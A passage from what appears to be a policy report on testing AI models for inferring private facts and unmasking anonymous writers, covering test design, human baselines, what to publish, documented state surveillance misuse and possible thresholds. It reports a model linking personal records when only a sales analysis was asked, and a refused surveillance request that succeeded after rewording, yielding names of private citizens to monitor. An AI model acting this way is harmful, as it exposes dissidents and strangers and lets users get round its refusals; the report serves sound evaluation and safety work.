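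The evaluation should also include requests that sound harmless. People with bad intentions can disguise what they want, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could reliably detect this, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. A model may also link records when the user only wanted a sales analysis, as happened in Ko and colleagues' benchmark. Using the same data for every request, as they did, ensures that any difference in linking comes from the wording.

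Including harmless requests also lets evaluators measure how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. On the ordinary analysis tasks, an instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's linking from 77% to 7%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 97% to 92%. GPT-5's linking fell from 13% to zero, but its completion rate fell more than Claude's, from 87% to 77%. A test made up only of requests to unmask people would miss this loss of usefulness and would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

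### Compared with whom?

Human baselines are often missing or vague. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for vision-language models and found that 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how long people had. The time limit matters a lot here because an investigator may find things in three hours that nobody would find in three minutes.

It would be best to compare models with both ordinary people and experts. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), people inferred an average of 36% of 12 personal facts from posts with text and images, and every model did better. On occupation, Gemini scored 92% and people 55%. This comparison is relevant to what a curious stranger could do, but a professional investigator might do far better. The choice of people also mattered in the photograph tests, where models were far ahead of ordinary people but closer to GeoGuessr champions.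 For personal facts, the people who write the answer key also shouldn't be in the baseline.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, would mostly apply to evaluations of this ability too. For human baselines, it asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

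Some privacy tests might lack a human baseline for a good reason. If a model identifies a stranger, the testers can delete the name from their log files, but they can't make a human participant forget it. Human baselines and uplift trials should therefore use invented people or volunteers who know that strangers will be looking for them, even if this makes the samples smaller and less typical.

### What to publish and whom to tell

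Ethics boards reviewed several of these studies, but approval left the researchers with decisions about what to release. They made different choices:

| Study | Published | Withheld | Developers told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Code, prompts and 525 synthetic examples | Real Reddit profiles | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google |
| Li | A general description of the method | Detailed prompts, code and identities | Anthropic |
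| Lermen and colleagues | A description of the method | Agent, its exact prompts, matching code and data | Not stated |
| Desai and colleagues | Prompt and overall results | Private reviews and all guesses about authors | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Wen and Li | Method and overall results | Interviews and the names behind them | Anthropic |

The disagreement about whether to publish prompts is smaller than it looks. Desai and colleagues published a prompt anyone could think of, since it does little more than ask who wrote a text. Lermen and colleagues had built a working system for matching accounts, and releasing it would have saved an attacker considerable effort. A reasonable rule is to publish whatever readers need to judge the result and withhold anything that would make the next attack much easier. That includes details of how someone got past a model's safeguards, which Li left out.

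Researchers should keep real names, guesses about names and the evidence behind them private, even when the texts are public. A wrong guess can hurt a stranger, and a list of correct guesses would identify people for an attacker. Synthetic data is easier to share, though Yukhymenko and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use theirs to train a better profiling model. Published data can also end up in future training sets, which gradually makes the test less reliable.

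Researchers should quickly notify whoever can reduce the harm. Li wrote to Anthropic one day after it released the interviews. When the danger comes from a model, its developer needs to know, though the developer of an open-weight model may be able to do little after release. Staab and colleagues gave the four companies access to all their data, including the real profiles. This let the companies check the findings, but it also passed labelled personal information to more people, when a sample of invented profiles might have been enough.

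Withholding so much makes the results hard to check. Wen and Li are designing a hosted service that would let approved researchers test models on their interviews, with safeguards to stop the models' answers from revealing who the interviews are about. Similarly, an outside evaluator could run a developer's model on private texts before release and return only the scores.

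## Should this count as a dangerous capability?

Whether developers should treat inferring private information as a dangerous capability depends partly on how people have used it. The best evidence comes from the developers' own reports on misuse.

### Documented misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. This table sorts eight of the report's surveillance cases by how much they relied on inference from incidental signals. The last column is a judgement based on Anthropic's descriptions, since Anthropic doesn't sort the cases this way.

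| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Inference from incidental signals |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial vendor, Iran and the Gulf | Sorting social-media users into groups | Central: location, politics and demographic group from posts |
| China-linked, Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling and recruiting informants | Central: personal weaknesses from group chats, accounts linked across platforms |
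| Two Iranian security units | Building surveillance tools, analysing 155,216 tweets | Some: political opposition from posts |
| Mali's state intelligence service | Writing phone-surveillance software | Some, in the finished system: voices matched across SIM cards, secret meetings |
| China-linked, religious leaders | Compiling dossiers | Little |
| China-linked, petitioners and dissidents | Daily reports, lists of people to control | Little |
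| China-linked, "public opinion monitoring" | Briefings on news and social media | Little |
| Iran-linked, Israelis and Jewish organisations | Adding public information to a list of targets | Little |

Inference played some part in half of these cases, usually alongside simpler methods. The Iranian units, for instance, also disguised a browser extension as a prayer-times tool and used it to harvest the identities of social-network users. In the other four cases, the operators mainly collected and summarised information about people and groups they were already watching.

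The Syrian case is the clearest example of harmful inference. An operator who spoke no Arabic had Claude search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operator then tried to recruit informants, and was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

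In Mali, by contrast, Claude wrote the software, and other models running on local computers did the analysis. A test of how well Claude infers private facts would not have measured its programming contribution.

None of the eight descriptions mentions a model naming an unknown writer from a text alone. This may be partly because Fable 5.2, the best model at that task, came out after the period Anthropic covers, and none of these operators used an earlier Fable model. Anthropic chose cases because they were notable or new, and it sees only its own customers, so the table can't show how common such misuse is.

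OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two requests that came closer to unmasking critics. Users with apparent links to Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia and who was funding an X account that criticised China's government. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the organisers' names or the source of the money. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model withheld the answers or couldn't find them, and a dangerous-capability evaluation would need to establish which.

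OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) linked accounts that seemed to come from China to an apparent surveillance operation. The 2026 edition describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to silence dissidents. According to the user, the campaign had published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website, and police had arrested a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The case shows what can happen to people who are exposed, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that AI inference exposed any of these people.

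There is less evidence about private stalkers. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that some users of GeoSpy, a specialised tool that identifies where photographs were taken, had asked for help stalking specific women. The company's founder pushed back, and GeoSpy closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. The requests show that some stalkers want this ability, but not how many have used it successfully.

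Lists of AI incidents can overstate how much harm has occurred. OECD's *AI Large Language Models Enable Mass Online Deanonymization, Threatening User Privacy*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classifies the experiments by Lermen and colleagues as realised harm. The experiments were research, and the researchers published no names.

There is strong evidence that AI helps governments watch people, and some evidence that inference from posts contributes to this. There is little evidence so far that anyone has used a model to identify anonymous strangers from their writing.

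### How severe is the harm?

Desai et al. and Lermen et al. both single out whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse as people whose safety may depend on anonymity. The harm is often irreversible. A woman hiding from a violent ex-partner can replace a leaked phone number, but if he works out her new town from a photograph, she may have to move again. An employee whose manager has identified her as the source of a complaint can't become anonymous again, and writers can't erase what existing models have learned about them.

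The main objection to counting this as a dangerous capability is that safety frameworks are meant for catastrophes. OpenAI's threshold, for example, is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's criteria don't mention inferring private information, so applying them here is this report's interpretation.

How far the harm falls below that bar depends on who is identifying people. Suppose a share *q* of correctly identified people are later killed or gravely injured. Reaching 2,000 victims would then take 2,000/*q* correct names. If *q* is one in 10,000, as it might be for ordinary forum users, that is 20 million names. If a violent government is hunting its opponents and *q* is one in 20, it is 40,000 names. Those would cost $240,000 at $6 each, the price for easily identified people. Even at $400 each, they would cost $16 million, which many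 governments could afford.

These values of *q* are invented, and the model would be only one cause of the deaths, since the government would still have to find its victims and decide to hurt them. But the calculation suggests that misuse by stalkers falls below the catastrophic bar more clearly than misuse by states does. Some of the most likely harms, such as imprisonment, exile and job loss, also count for little toward that bar.

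Private inference could also contribute to cybersecurity risk, which OpenAI already tracks. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents searched public information and built comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets. The agents used the profiles to write deceptive emails, and people clicked the links about as often as those in emails written by human experts. Evaluators could therefore add private inference to their cybersecurity tests without creating a new category.

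The severity objection is a strong reason not to give private inference the same status as biological weapons, but a much weaker reason not to test for it, because OpenAI already has research categories for capabilities that don't meet its criteria.

### Could investigators already do this?

Another objection is that AI adds nothing new. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, partly supports this view. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), he says AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Other methods can also expose people on a large scale. Lermen and colleagues mention that Ederer and colleagues recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of posts on an economists' forum without a language model, by exploiting how the forum generated usernames.

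But lower costs let a government reach more of the people it already wanted to watch. According to Anthropic, the Chinese operation against religious leaders once employed many teams of analysts but had shrunk to a single office that used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens.

The objection is therefore stronger for a cardinal than for an ordinary churchgoer, who was once not important enough to justify an analyst's time. That could make the danger new even by OpenAI's criteria, which take cost into account.

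### Would anyone notice without a test?

The ability to name a text's author can improve quickly, as it did between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If it improves as models become more capable in general, a developer could release a much more dangerous model without realising it. This argument for testing is a reconstruction, but the results of Desai and colleagues support it. They published about three weeks after Fable's release, which is fast for outside researchers, but people could have misused the model in the meantime.

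One could object that an expert who builds a privacy test has less time to work on testing for biological weapons or cyberattack capabilities. The computing costs, at least, are small. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 in total on all their experiments with web-searching agents. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to run GPT-6.1 Sol on the related task of telling human from AI writing.

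Staff time is the greater expense, particularly for collecting fresh texts and recruiting people for comparison. A developer could limit this by running a small test on every new model and a full study only when the score jumps. The scarcity objection is therefore a good reason to keep routine tests small, but not to skip them.

A public benchmark could also make the problem worse by giving developers a score to improve and showing attackers which model to choose. This objection, too, is a reconstruction, though Lermen and colleagues withheld their code because of a similar danger. They still published their findings, arguing that people need to know about the threat while attacks still take some skill.

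Desai and colleagues make a stronger case for publishing, because their method takes no skill. Withholding the results would mainly have kept writers from learning about the risk. An attacker can also compare several models for a few dollars, so a published ranking saves them little effort. A developer can avoid most of the remaining danger by keeping the test items private and publishing only the scores.

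### Journalists, rescuers and police

Working out where a photograph was taken also has good uses in journalism and rescue work. Privacy International, one of the technology's strongest critics, accepts that it may help investigative journalists. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reported that the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department had bought access to GeoSpy for criminal investigations.

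Developers test for many dangerous capabilities that also have good uses. The knowledge that helps a terrorist make a pathogen also helps a scientist make a vaccine. Classifying a capability as dangerous leads to safeguards, but not necessarily to a ban.

The difficulty is designing safeguards that let the right people through. A company can check that a biologist works at a recognised laboratory, but it has no comparable way to vet a freelance journalist, or a woman who wants to know who is sending her anonymous threats. Trusting governments by default wouldn't solve this. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance system, for example, designed it to avoid a legal requirement for court orders.

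heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* quotes a distinction that may be more useful than one based on who is asking. It contrasts police locating a photo that is evidence in a serious crime with using the same tool "en masse" to build a database. A developer can see how many requests an account makes more easily than it can judge the user's motives. But a limit on volume would not stop a stalker who has only one target.

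A developer's tests of its own models also don't cover specialised tools such as GeoSpy. *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025) quotes GeoSpy's co-creator Dan Heinen, who compares using a language model for geolocation to performing surgery with a chainsaw. Heinen has an interest in saying so, and general-purpose models have beaten specialised research systems in fairer tests. If he is right about GeoSpy, though, testing chatbots would understate what a well-equipped police force can do.

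### Would privacy law work better?

In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) rely more on regulation than on developers' goodwill. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets, requiring more openness about what those sets contain, building privacy into systems from the start and restricting what models may reveal. They found that six major US developers use customers' chats for training by default, and that at least two chatbots offer no way to opt out.

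Collecting less data would help against some forms of identification, since a model trained on less of people's writing should name fewer authors. But much of that writing is books and papers that people signed because they wanted credit. A model that had never seen the names couldn't tell a student who wrote a famous novel. Removing names from the training data also wouldn't stop an agent from finding them on the web.

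Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to gather thousands of complete posting histories, but they wouldn't protect someone whose employer already has the unsigned complaint.

The law also has gaps. King and Saade call existing privacy frameworks, including the GDPR, "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build these models, and point out that neither the EU nor the United States has comprehensive rules that could change this. Better laws would still do little to restrain a state security service spying on its own citizens.

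The best reply to the objection is that privacy law needs tests too. If a law restricted what models may reveal, regulators would have to check whether models complied. A developer that removed personal data from its training set would also want to know whether identification had become harder. The objection shows only that testing isn't enough by itself.

### What four policies would trigger

Testing could lead to very different consequences, depending on where it fits into a developer's rules. This comparison is a reconstruction based on existing frameworks and tests:

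| Policy | What a bad result would trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of disclosure behaviour only | Training or filters to make the model refuse more often | Hidden ability goes unmeasured |
| Routine reporting in system cards | Public criticism, and evidence for regulators and customers | No required response |
| Testing by outside bodies | A warning to the developer, and to the public if published | Often comes after release and binds nobody |
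| Tracked category with thresholds | Required safeguards before release | Hard to set a useful threshold |

Tests of disclosure behaviour alone would be the easiest to add, since developers already run similar ones. But the number of refusals can be misleading. Through the API, Fable 5.2 refused in writing to name an author or called the author "anonymous" in 162 answers. Only 50 of these mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. In most of the "anonymous" answers, the model's stated reason was a lack of evidence, so a more capable model might have given a name.

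Refusals are also unreliable under pressure. In one of Anthropic's Chinese cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to monitor, question or stop from filing complaints. Claude refused many of the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but often helped them write surveillance software. Klein told Axios that some users switch to open models when they meet too many obstacles, so refusals may move the misuse elsewhere.

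Routine reporting would let outsiders track changes in this ability. If OpenAI had repeated GPT-4V's photo-location test in the system card for every later model, readers would have seen when the reassuring result no longer held. Reporting would not oblige a company to act on the result, but under the EU's code it could make it harder for a developer to argue that it saw no risk to privacy.

Outside organizations already do some of this work, such as the photo-location tests in Privacy International's report. They can compare competing companies' models on the same texts and test open-weight models whose developers publish no privacy results. But to influence a release, they need access to the model beforehand, and the developer has to agree in advance what will happen if the model does badly.

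A tracked category is the only one of the four options that would itself require safeguards before release. Its value depends on the threshold. A developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that could identify the owners of pseudonymous accounts with 90% precision and 50% recall, but Lermen and colleagues' agent already passed that threshold on Hacker News users in February 2026. Open-weight models now do about as well as closed ones when they can search the web, so safeguards on one company's model would leave attackers with many other models to use.

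A threshold could instead cover people whom models can't yet identify. Even at its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 named only about 8% of unfamiliar Reddit users. A developer could commit to a full evaluation, and to any safeguards it showed were needed, if a new model scored above, say, 20% on a test like this. A result that high would mean the danger was spreading from people with a long public record to people with almost none. Open-weight models would probably reach the same level later, so the safeguards would give websites and their users time to prepare.
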